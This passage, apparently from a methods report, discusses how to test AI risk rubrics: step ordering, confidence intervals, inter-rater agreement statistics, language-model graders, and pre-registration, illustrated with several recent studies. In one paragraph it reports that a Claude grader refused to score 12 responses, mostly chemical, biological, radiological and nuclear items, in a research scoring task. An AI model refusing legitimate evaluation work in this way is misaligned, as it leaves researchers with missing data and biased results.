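The step difficulties come from the row for moderate incidents, whose case level is zero. A step's difficulty is therefore the logarithm of the count at the level below divided by the count at the level the step leads into. This is log(18 ÷ 7) = 0.9 for the step into level 3 and log(7 ÷ 11) = −0.5 for the step into level 4.

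No rater used level 5, so the data can't show where it begins. The incidents may not have been bad enough, or the descriptor may be so extreme that raters would never choose it.

Level 3 has a less obvious fault in that it is not the most likely score for any incident. It has more than ten scores, and its average case level falls between those of levels 2 and 4, as it should. But the steps are disordered, because the step into level 4 is easier than the step into level 3. Raters favour level 3 over level 2 only for incidents above 0.9, and for those incidents they already favour level 4 over level 3.

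Specialists disagree about how serious this is. Andrich (1996), in *Category Ordering and their Utility*, takes disordered steps as a sign that people can't tell two levels apart, and shows an example where merging five levels into three puts the steps in order. Merging levels 3 and 4 in the invented data would do the same, giving steps of −1.5 and 0. Linacre holds that disordered steps don't mean the levels themselves are out of order. A narrowly defined level can produce them, and whether to merge it should depend on why the level exists. For AI risk rubrics, Linacre's advice seems safer. If level 3 leads to a warning and level 4 stops a model's release, merging them would remove a distinction the company needs. Rewording level 3 to cover a wider range of incidents would be better.

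Average case levels that are out of order are more worrying, because cases with a higher score then have less of the property on average. In Linacre's example of 105 creativity ratings on a nine-level scale, people rated 6 had a lower average (−0.46) than people rated 5 (−0.04). But only six ratings were at level 6, so this could be chance.

In a sound scale, the steps between levels and the average levels both rise. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports this pattern in four-level answers to a set of questions about PCs, with steps at −3.59, 0.04 and 3.55 and average levels that rise from −5.46 to 4.77.

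High agreement among raters doesn't show that a scale's levels are in order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most of them with five levels. The levels had no overall order on the three gravest questions, on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Human raters had also had trouble with the genocide question, and the researchers who built the collection of comments had already reduced it to two levels. AI risk rubrics may well have the same weakness for the most severe harms, where raters have the fewest examples to compare.

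Sachdeva and Boudol recommend finding such faults in a pilot and merging levels before the instrument goes into use. Merging levels is a revision, so the revised version needs testing on new cases. Smith, Wakely and de Kruif did this in a study summarised in Linacre's guidelines. They found that four levels represented 330 schoolchildren's answers better than the original ten, then gave the four-level version to 668 other children and got similar results.

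For the GovAI rubric, three raters grading twelve frameworks on seven criteria would produce 252 grades. That may be enough to see which grades raters avoid. But the grades would be evidence about only twelve documents, and if none of them deserves an A, the step from B to A would remain untested.

### What twenty cases can show

The scribe audit's severity rubric illustrates how little a small sample can establish. It has three levels. A critical error would plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. The written rubric seems to help graders agree. Two language models grading without it barely agreed (kappa 0.18), and another pair using it reached 0.66, although the two pairs also graded different details.

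A physician used the rubric to grade 20 facts missing from notes, without seeing the grades that the language models had given. Fourteen of the 20 grades matched, or 70%. Fox and colleagues calculated a 95% interval with Wilson's formula, where p is the share of matches, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 20, the interval for the true rate of agreement is 48% to 86%. Larger samples narrow it slowly.

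| Matches | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 86% |
| 56 of 80 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

A study of the twelve existing company frameworks could do no better than the top row if nine grades matched.

The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose the facts to cover all three levels, and picked eight of them because the language models had disagreed about their severity. The physician was also the only rater, an author of the study and the person who wrote the rubric. A larger sample would not fix this, because the test would still compare the models with the physician's own reading of the wording. The physician kept only three of the seven "critical" grades and lowered the other four, so the top level may be the least certain.

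The outside clinician, who had no part in the study, later graded 12 of the audit's confirmed errors and matched the existing grade on nine. The physician graded another 20 and matched 16. None of these 32 grades was more than one level off, so Fox and colleagues conclude that the rubric is reproducible to within one level. But the models had graded 476 of the 617 errors critical, 140 supporting and only one peripheral. Someone who graded every error critical would match 77% of those grades and be two levels off only once. The two clinicians matched 25 of 32, or 78%. The outside clinician lowered three grades from critical to supporting, so they were not simply grading everything critical. Still, a set with almost no peripheral errors is a poor test of a three-level scale. The 20 constructed facts were a better test because they covered every level.

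A small pilot can also miss a common problem. The scribe researchers checked how often their system had rejected a reported omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. They found no examples in a pilot of 15 rejections, but ten in a later check of 40. Finding none in 15 rules out only shares above about 18%, with 95% confidence, and ten in 40 is compatible with a share as low as 14%, so the two results are just about consistent.

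### A top level that nothing has reached

Many AI risk scales have a top level, like level 5 in the invented data, with no real case to score, so constructed scenarios are the only direct way to test its descriptor. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practices among AI developers, companies already work with experts to write scenarios of severe harm, usually based on historical data and forecasts of what models will be able to do. Published scenarios are another source, though not all are detailed enough to score. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found 40 that fitted official definitions of loss of control, then checked whether each was concrete enough to compare with the others.

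A pilot of the top level could use ten scenarios meant for that level and ten meant for the level below, in random order. If raters working separately place nearly all of them where the writers intended, they understand the boundary the same way. If they disagree, their comments may show why. For example, one rater might count only deaths that have already happened, while another includes those likely to follow.

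Raters' agreement on constructed scenarios can't show that real cases would resemble those scenarios. The scenario writers have read the same forecasts as the rubric's authors and may share their blind spots. They may also borrow phrases from the rubric's descriptors, in which case raters only have to match words. A real catastrophe might develop through a chain of events that nobody wrote down, and raters might then find that no level describes it.

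Some of this is avoidable if the scenario writers work without seeing the rubric and other people decide afterwards which level each scenario belongs to. Fox and colleagues took a similar precaution in the scribe audit, where one author wrote ten consultations without knowing about the traps in the others. Notes from those ten averaged fewer confirmed errors (0.30 per note compared with 0.48), but the sample was too small to show whether the traps made a difference.

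Raters could also receive a scenario in instalments, as they would learn of a real event. The first might be a brief news report with no death toll, and the next a company statement denying responsibility. A descriptor that raters apply easily to the full scenario may be useless on the first day, when an official has to decide what to do.

Experiments can test parts of a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations in which novices attempt a safe version of the steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. If the model helps them succeed, that part of the scenario becomes more credible. The attack would rank at the top of a severity scale because of the number of people it would kill, and the simulation does not measure that number.

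## Agreement between raters, human and machine

Agreement between independent raters is the easiest evidence to gather once a rubric's wording is final, because it takes only a few raters and the existing cases.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but it can be high even if the raters pay no attention to the cases. Suppose two people each mark 5% of a set of transcripts as dangerous, choosing at random. The probability that both mark a given transcript is 0.05 × 0.05, and the probability that both leave it unmarked is 0.95 × 0.95, so they will agree on about 90% of the transcripts. Serious incidents are rare in most collections, so raw agreement tends to make AI risk rubrics look more reliable than they are.

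Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each used the levels as often as they actually did:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this invented example, two raters score 100 incidents on three levels.

| | B: low | B: medium | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| A: medium | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
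| A: high | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 40 + 15 + 15 = 70 of the 100 incidents. By chance they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the 100, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.52.

This calculation treats a disagreement between low and high as no worse than one between low and medium. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a difference of one level counts as 1 and a difference of two levels as 4:

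weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement

The raters differ by one level on 30 incidents and never by two, so their mean squared difference is 0.30. By chance, they would differ by one level on 42% of incidents and by two on 20%, which gives 0.42 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.22. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 0.30 ÷ 1.22 = 0.75. Unweighted kappa for the same table is 0.52, so a study that reports kappa should state whether it is weighted. If a company withholds a model only when the score is high, it should calculate kappa for high scores against all others, which here gives 0.69.

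Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa but works with any number of raters and with missing scores. The researcher chooses how to count disagreements depending on whether scores are categories, ordered levels or quantities. Alpha estimates chance disagreement by pooling everyone's scores, so it falls when one rater is always stricter than another. If one rater gave every case a 4 and another gave every case a 2, alpha would be close to −1.

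The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases:

ICC = case variance ÷ (case variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

One version leaves out the rater variance, which makes sense if only the ranking of cases matters. A regulator who inspects every company with a C or lower needs the version above, which includes it, because a strict rater would give more companies those grades.

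The right statistic depends on the study's design. This table follows the recommendations in *Measurement Without Validity*. They include Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

| Raters | Type of score | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both scoring every case | Unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two, both scoring every case | Ordered levels | Weighted kappa or alpha |
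| Two, both scoring every case | Continuous quantity | ICC |
| Three or more, the same number for each case | Unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more, the same number for each case | Ordered levels or quantities | Alpha |
| Scores missing, or a varying number of raters | Any | Alpha |

If three people graded company frameworks from A to F on the GovAI rubric, they should report an alpha that accounts for the order of the grades.

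### The mental-health study

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists grade 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. The rubric had eight criteria, each with five levels and detailed descriptors. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together, then each graded every reply alone. The table shows four of the criteria, including those with the lowest and highest agreement.

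| Criterion | ICC, single rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Only about 19% of the variation in severity scores came from differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where their scores averaged 0.60 points from the mean. They disagreed least on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.46 points).

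In interviews after the grading, each psychiatrist described a different clinical outlook. The first prioritized avoiding harm, the second cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and the third stressed the user's cultural context. They differed most clearly on boundaries. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the first had given a 4.

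Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent professional philosophies rather than error. The interviews support this, but the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. People can also score by feel and find a principle afterwards. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists from each school and check whether they agree more within schools than between them.

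The negative alphas are easy to misread. Jafari and colleagues take the one for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, so on average the scores rose and fell together, if only barely. The constant gap between raters is enough to explain the negative alpha, since the first psychiatrist averaged 3.82 on this criterion and the third 2.13. (A Rasch model could adjust for a rater who is uniformly severe, but not for one who is severe only about disclaimers.)

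The low ICC for severity may also be partly due to how similar the replies were. The third psychiatrist's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, and the raters' averages differed by less than three quarters of a point, so most scores were near one end of the scale. When cases hardly differ, small disagreements between raters account for most of the variation in scores. The same psychiatrists might have had a much higher ICC on a set that mixed harmless replies with plainly dangerous ones.

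It is unclear which end of the severity scale meant more harm, because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another. If 5 was best, the third psychiatrist was the most lenient of the three on harm, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of that psychiatrist as consistently strict.

The psychiatrists' severity and likelihood scores also correlated at 0.914, which suggests they barely distinguished the two criteria. Many risk rubrics multiply likelihood by severity, and with raters like these, the product would be close to the square of one general impression.

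### What averaging can and can't do

Averaging several raters makes a score more stable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For severity, r is 0.186 and k is 3, so the formula gives 0.558 ÷ 1.372 = 0.407. This matches the reported 0.406 apart from rounding. To find how many raters a target reliability R requires, the formula can be rearranged:

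k = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

A reliability of 0.80 would require 0.80 × 0.814 ÷ (0.186 × 0.20) = 17.5, or 18 psychiatrists. The 95% interval for r runs from 0.102 to 0.272, so the number could be from 11 to 36. Boundaries would need 42 psychiatrists. Few organisers could recruit that many psychiatrists, and finding 18 people qualified to grade AI safety frameworks would probably be harder.

The formula assumes that the new raters resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent. If both assumptions hold, a second panel of 18 would produce nearly the same averages as the first, but those averages may not measure severity.

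Jafari and colleagues object that an average of conflicting standards matches no expert's judgement. That alone isn't a fault, since the average of several guesses at a crate's weight can be closer to the truth than any single guess, even if nobody guessed it. But those guesses are all of the same quantity. On boundaries, one psychiatrist was scoring whether a reply disclosed that it came from an AI, and another whether it referred the user to a professional. A reply with a referral but no disclosure might get a 4 and a 2, and one with a disclosure but no referral might get a 2 and a 4. Both would average 3, although they have opposite faults.

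An average like this measures the typical opinion of the people on the panel, so whoever chooses the panel in effect chooses the standard, probably without meaning to. Suppose 12 of 18 psychiatrists give a reply a 4 and the other six give it a 2. The average is 3.33, which passes if the passing score is 3. On a panel with the proportions reversed, the average is 2.67 and the same reply fails.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would bring raters to agree, since someone would have to give up a defensible philosophy. *Measurement Without Validity* concludes from the same results that the construct was not specified well enough to measure reliably. The second explanation seems closer to the truth for boundaries. A descriptor could require the reply to state that it comes from an AI, and a psychiatrist who thinks such statements pointless could still check for one.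 The argument would then properly be about whether the rubric should reward disclosure. A more specific descriptor would help less with severity, because the psychiatrists had to imagine the user and could each imagine a different person.

If the wording has to stay fixed, raters can state their outlook before they start, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, and the organisers can report scores separately for each outlook. The organisers could also ask each rater to score some cases by another rater's standard. If the third psychiatrist could reproduce the first one's scores, the two would differ only in what they think a reply should do. If not, they would also be reading the replies differently.

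### The suicide-risk study

In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) found much better agreement on a task that looks similar. They collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, wrote a four-level scale and labelled every post. From lowest to highest, the levels are no sign of personal risk, passive thoughts of death, mention of methods or access to means, and a past or imminent attempt.

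To check the labels, Kim and two other psychiatrists independently graded 20 randomly chosen posts without seeing the original labels. Each pair of raters differed on two or three posts, and never by more than one level. Quadratic-weighted kappa was between 0.938 and 0.957. The weighting raises kappa here because it counts one-level disagreements for little. If the 20 posts had the same mix of levels as the full set, unweighted kappa would be about 0.79 to 0.86, which is still high.

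| | Mental-health replies | Suicide-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the raters judged | A model's reply to someone they could not see | A person's own account of their state |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds | The rubric's author and two colleagues from his department |
| Joint practice | 90 minutes | None |
| Cases that all three graded | 360 | 20 |
| Spread of cases | Severity scores mostly near one end | All four levels in the full set, with extra posts at the ends |
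| Agreement | ICC of 0.186 for severity | Weighted kappa of 0.938 to 0.957 |

Quadratic-weighted kappa is closely related to the ICC, so the choice of statistic explains little of the gap. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of it. If a post says that its writer has chosen a method, a rater can match it to a descriptor, whereas the harm from a chatbot's reply depends on who reads it and what they do next. Posts that range from general remarks to accounts of attempts are also easier to tell apart than replies that are nearly all alike.

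Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Colleagues in one department treat similar patients and may have picked up the same habits, so psychiatrists from elsewhere might agree less. But the organisers held no practice session, so the agreement can't have come from rules the raters worked out together for the study, which is a common problem when raters are trained.

Twenty posts is also a very small sample. None of the 20 showed a disagreement of two levels, but the true rate of such disagreements could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Passive thoughts of death made up about a tenth of the full set, so the sample probably included only about two such posts. Krishnan and colleagues found that level the hardest for every automated method. They claim only that clinicians other than the author can understand the rubric, which seems justified.

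Raters using the GovAI rubric can check a framework's text to see whether it promises an outside audit, but whether its safety margins are adequate depends on events that nobody has seen. They will probably agree more on external scrutiny than on robustness, so a study of the rubric should report agreement on each criterion separately. Outsiders can't compare agreement across criteria for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index because the institute does not disclose its reviewers' individual grades.

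### Language-model raters

Language models can score thousands of cases cheaply, and like human raters, they agree more when they have a written rubric. In Fox and colleagues' study of omissions from medical notes, kappa rose from 0.177 without the severity rubric (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31) to 0.662 with it (0.59 to 0.73). Chance can't explain the rise, since the intervals are far apart.

The rubric may not explain all of the higher agreement. The two models that graded without a rubric were successive versions from one family and graded 171 details, while the two that used the rubric came from different families and graded 683. In another comparison, within a single family, grades given with the rubric agreed with grades given without it at a kappa of only 0.39, so the rubric changed many grades. Both models that used the rubric graded more severely than either of the models grading without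 it. The rubric therefore shifted the standard as well as bringing the raters closer together, and agreement between models can't show whether the new standard is better.

An organiser also has to decide how to present a rubric to a model. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five methods. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt. In three others, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail, splits it into weighted sub-criteria, or checks a list one item at a time. In the fifth, a program tunes the prompt on artificial examples. The researchers measured the average distance between the model's and the experts' scores as a share of the scale.

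The simplest method, using the whole rubric, was usually best or close to it. On replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% with the whole rubric, 24% with sub-criteria and 44% with the rewritten rubric. On school essays, all three methods had average errors of 13% to 14%. This is convenient for someone testing a rubric whose wording is fixed, because using the whole rubric doesn't change the wording.

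The report's headline result, an error reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points, is weaker evidence for simplicity because the baseline models also received the whole rubric in one prompt. That comparison is therefore between stronger and weaker models. The models were also older, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and newer ones might handle sub-criteria better.

Average error, like raw agreement, makes no allowance for chance. In RAND's test on biology tasks, the automatically tuned prompt had an error of exactly 18.8% with each of four models. That would happen if the prompt led all four to give every case the same score. If so, a grader could ignore the cases and still have a seemingly respectable average error of less than a fifth of the scale.

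Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for each of two tasks. The model's error was about 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on essays, a statistically significant difference, and about the same on biology questions. Dev and colleagues recommend using models to replace or assist non-expert graders in large evaluations. These results would not justify replacing the experts who judge severe risks, since expert scores were the standard used to measure error.

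*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes an independent project that scores models on severe risks, specifically the four systemic risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The table compares the project's two language-model raters, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-4.5, with its two human raters, who scored only a small sample of the responses.

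| Pair of raters | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 0.86 (1,884) | 0.76 (3,000) | 0.78 (550) | 0.84 (6,605) | 0.83 (12,039) |
| Human and GPT | 0.84 (15) | 0.89 (25) | 1.00 (5) | 0.66 (50) | 0.78 (95) |
| Human and Claude | 1.00 (5) | 0.84 (25) | 1.00 (4) | 0.71 (49) | 0.79 (83) |
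| Two humans | 0.84 (15) | 0.78 (25) | 1.00 (5) | 0.79 (50) | 0.82 (95) |

The figures are Cohen's kappas, with the number of responses in brackets. Overall, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The perfect kappas for loss of control are based on five responses at most, and by Wilson's formula, five matches out of five are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 57%. On manipulation, which made up more than half of the human sample, the models agreed with each other (0.84) more than they agreed with people (0.66 and 0.71). The samples are too small to be sure that this difference is real, but it would be consistent with an error shared by the two models.

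Claude refused to score 12 responses, 10 of which were among the 15 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its perfect agreement on those risks therefore covers only the five responses it scored, which were probably the milder ones. Alpha can be calculated with missing scores, but it can't show how a rater would have scored the cases it refused, so a person should score them.

### Errors that raters share

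Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Suppose two raters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and half of the true answers are yes. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases and kappa is 0.36. If they make the same errors, they agree on every case and kappa is 1, even though both are still wrong 20% of the time.

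Language models are likely to share mistakes because developers train them on similar text. For example, Fox and colleagues found that eight model setups had trouble detecting missing facts. All but one of the other judges they tried had the same trouble, and having several models vote did not fix it. Two such judges could easily agree that a note with a dangerous omission was fine. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught outright errors. A human rater could therefore reveal a mistake that a second model would probably repeat.

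The model did better when it listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Two versions of this method caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of sound notes. RAND found no consistent advantage in checking a list item by item, but it measured the accuracy of overall scores, whereas Fox and colleagues measured whether a judge noticed omissions. A model that grades company frameworks has to score accurately and notice omissions, so it would make sense to give it the whole rubric for grading and a separate list of expected commitments to look for.

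*Measurement Without Validity* advises using models from at least two companies, since models from one family may agree with each other too easily. This removes only the errors specific to one family, and adding models doesn't guarantee accuracy. The paper cites work by Gurram in which a panel of three models agreed with human annotators less well (kappa 0.43) than one small model did (0.57). The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.84 with each other.

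A model can also share the rubric author's errors. In the suicide-risk study, Kim wrote the scale, labelled all 516 posts, and wrote the grading prompt for the language models. The best of these models agreed with his labels at a weighted kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a commercial moderation tool that had no such prompt. If Kim draws the line between passive thoughts and active planning in an unusual place, the prompt probably leads the models to draw it there too, which raises their agreement with his labels.

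Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a method with a better score agrees more closely with one clinician but isn't necessarily more correct. Kim wrote the scale and the prompt before he labelled any posts, so he couldn't have adjusted them to fit the labels, but he brought the same views to all three tasks. To avoid this problem, they say, a second clinical team would need to write its own rubric and label the posts independently. A less demanding test of an existing rubric would have outside experts assign the reference scores from its printed wording alone, and have someone other than the rubric's author write the prompt.

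### What researchers report and where thresholds come from

Many studies give readers no way to judge agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Another five gave only raw agreement, 11 used a statistic that didn't suit the design, and two used a suitable one but didn't explain how to interpret the result. The remaining 11 met the survey's standard.

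The count of 26 somewhat overstates how many researchers were negligent. Some of those papers score agents with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, so there is no second rater to compare. A few of the 55 papers involved no grading. The author also chose the papers to illustrate different failings, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

The survey tested its own reliability by having three language models code all 55 papers independently of the author. The models and the author agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha 0.834), but much less on whether that statistic suited the design (alpha 0.536). Their four estimates of the share of papers at fault ranged from 61% to 84%. As in the two psychiatric studies, raters agreed more on what a text states than on whether it was good enough. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each judgement,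 and about a tenth of the quotations did not appear in the paper. Anyone who uses model raters should check their quotations automatically, which is easy to do.

The survey proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a model or has complied with a rule. The survey acknowledges that, by this standard, its own finding on unsuitable statistics isn't reliable enough even for exploratory work.

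The usual thresholds come from other fields. In 1977, Landis and Koch called kappas for categorical data moderate above 0.40 and substantial above 0.60, but described these divisions as arbitrary. Krippendorff, who works on text analysis, asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. For psychological tests, Cicchetti proposed in 1994 that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 or above is good, and 0.75 or above is excellent. A coefficient of 0.66, about what the two models in the omission study reached, would count as substantial, good, or too low even for tentative conclusions, depending on the scale. The new proposals mostly adapt Krippendorff's figures and do not derive them from the consequences of a wrong decision.

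A more useful approach is to work out how often a second rater would change the decision. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, raters are equally strict, and the cut score is in the middle. The probability that two raters whose scores correlate at r put a case on opposite sides of the cut is then arccos(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians.

| Correlation between raters | Cases on opposite sides of the cut |
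|---|---|
| 0.19 | 44% |
| 0.67 | 27% |
| 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Even at 0.80, the strictest of the proposed thresholds, one case in five would fall on the other side of the cutoff if a different rater scored it. That might be acceptable for deciding whom to inspect first, but hardly for deciding whether to release a model based on one rater's score. The share is smaller if most cases are far from the cutoff or if the decision uses an average of several raters' scores. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.70 barely changes the share.

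### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Low agreement between raters limits how well their scores can predict outcomes. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If a different psychiatrist had scored each reply in the mental-health study, the severity scores could have correlated with later harm at no more than √0.186 ≈ 0.43. Averaging three psychiatrists' scores for each reply would have raised the limit to 0.64.

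High agreement between raters does not guarantee that a rubric is valid. *Measurement Without Validity* gives the example of a program that grades answers to a question about the capital of France by checking for the word "Paris". The program is perfectly reliable because it grades the same answer the same way every time, but it would accept an answer saying that the capital is Madrid, not Paris.

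Careful raters can all make the same mistake, as the three models in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* did with L6 chains. The researchers could spot the mistake because they already knew which chains belonged at L6. People who grade company frameworks have no such answer key, so if they all give a company a B for robustness, no one can tell from the grades whether its safeguards deserve it.

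## Pre-registration, freezing and revision

A rubric can pass or fail a test of agreement depending on choices that researchers make after seeing the scores. In the invented example of two raters and 100 incidents, kappa was 0.52, weighted kappa was 0.75, and kappa for high scores against all others was 0.69. With a pass mark of 0.70, the rubric passes on weighted kappa and fails on the other two. A researcher who wanted it to pass could report only the weighted kappa, and readers would not know about the other results.

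### Freezing the text and registering the study

Freezing a rubric means no longer changing its text. Pre-registering a study of the rubric means publishing a dated plan before anyone sees the results. Researchers can do either without the other. They could freeze the GovAI rubric as published but wait for the grades before choosing which frameworks to count, or they could register a pilot of a draft that they expect to rewrite.

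The table lists what a registration should contain, with examples for a study of the GovAI rubric.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rubric | The text of September 2024, with its version number and a copy of the file |
| Construct | A definition of "acceptable" risk |
| Sample | All twelve company frameworks, as they stood on a stated date |
| Raters | Three people with no ties to the companies and no joint practice |
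| Statistic | Krippendorff's alpha for ordered grades, separately for each criterion |
| Pass mark | An alpha of 0.70, with a reason for choosing it |
| Exclusions and gaps | What to do if a rater skips a criterion or a company withdraws its framework |
| Unforeseen cases | A default rule, and someone to apply it who has not seen the results |
| Prediction | The alpha that the researchers expect |
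| Consequence | What the researchers will do if the rubric fails |

*SAPI Expanded Checklist* (2025), a guide to writing statistical analysis plans, includes version numbers among the details to give for linked documents.

Language-model raters need a longer pre-registration entry. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices of prompt, model, temperature (how random the model's answers are), random seed and parsing rule (how a program extracts the score from an answer). Even with a single seed, five prompts, three models, two temperatures and two parsing rules give 60 combinations. Papers typically report only one, and extra runs cost little, so researchers can routinely search for a good result without anyone noticing.

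Registration also stops people from choosing a cut score to suit a result. Otherwise, a company whose model scores 62 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capability could set the cut score at 65 and release the model.

Pre-registration can't fix a badly chosen construct. Researchers could register a plan to grade robustness by the number of pages a framework spends on testing, follow it exactly, and still not measure robustness.

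### A registered trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without language models or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

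The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before participants began work (#235922). They registered a fuller analysis plan after the start, but before the people analysing the data knew who had used AI (#249463). The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The planned test found no significant benefit (P = 0.759). Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

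The registered result carries more weight as a test of whether AI helped. Readers know that the researchers did not choose the outcome because of how it turned out, but they can't know this about the pooled estimate. Hong and colleagues chose sensibly among four versions of their model, keeping the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, and the other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But they decided to pool after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval does not account for other analyses they might have reported instead.

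The registered result is still imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI helped. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and may be the better guess at the size of the effect, but another trial would have to register it as a prediction and test it.

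Without a registration, the cell culture task could easily have become the headline result. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference was significant (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four single-task outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

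Hong and colleagues also departed from their first registration and reported the changes. They replaced a z-test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better. The z-test would have given a P of about 0.64, so the change didn't affect the conclusion. After the study ended, they lowered the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach it. This change is more worrying because it affects the main outcome. But they made it before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either group.

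Registered predictions also help us judge the people who make them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the three core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both were too high, the second by a factor of five. People who write a priori rubrics use the same kind of judgement to set thresholds.

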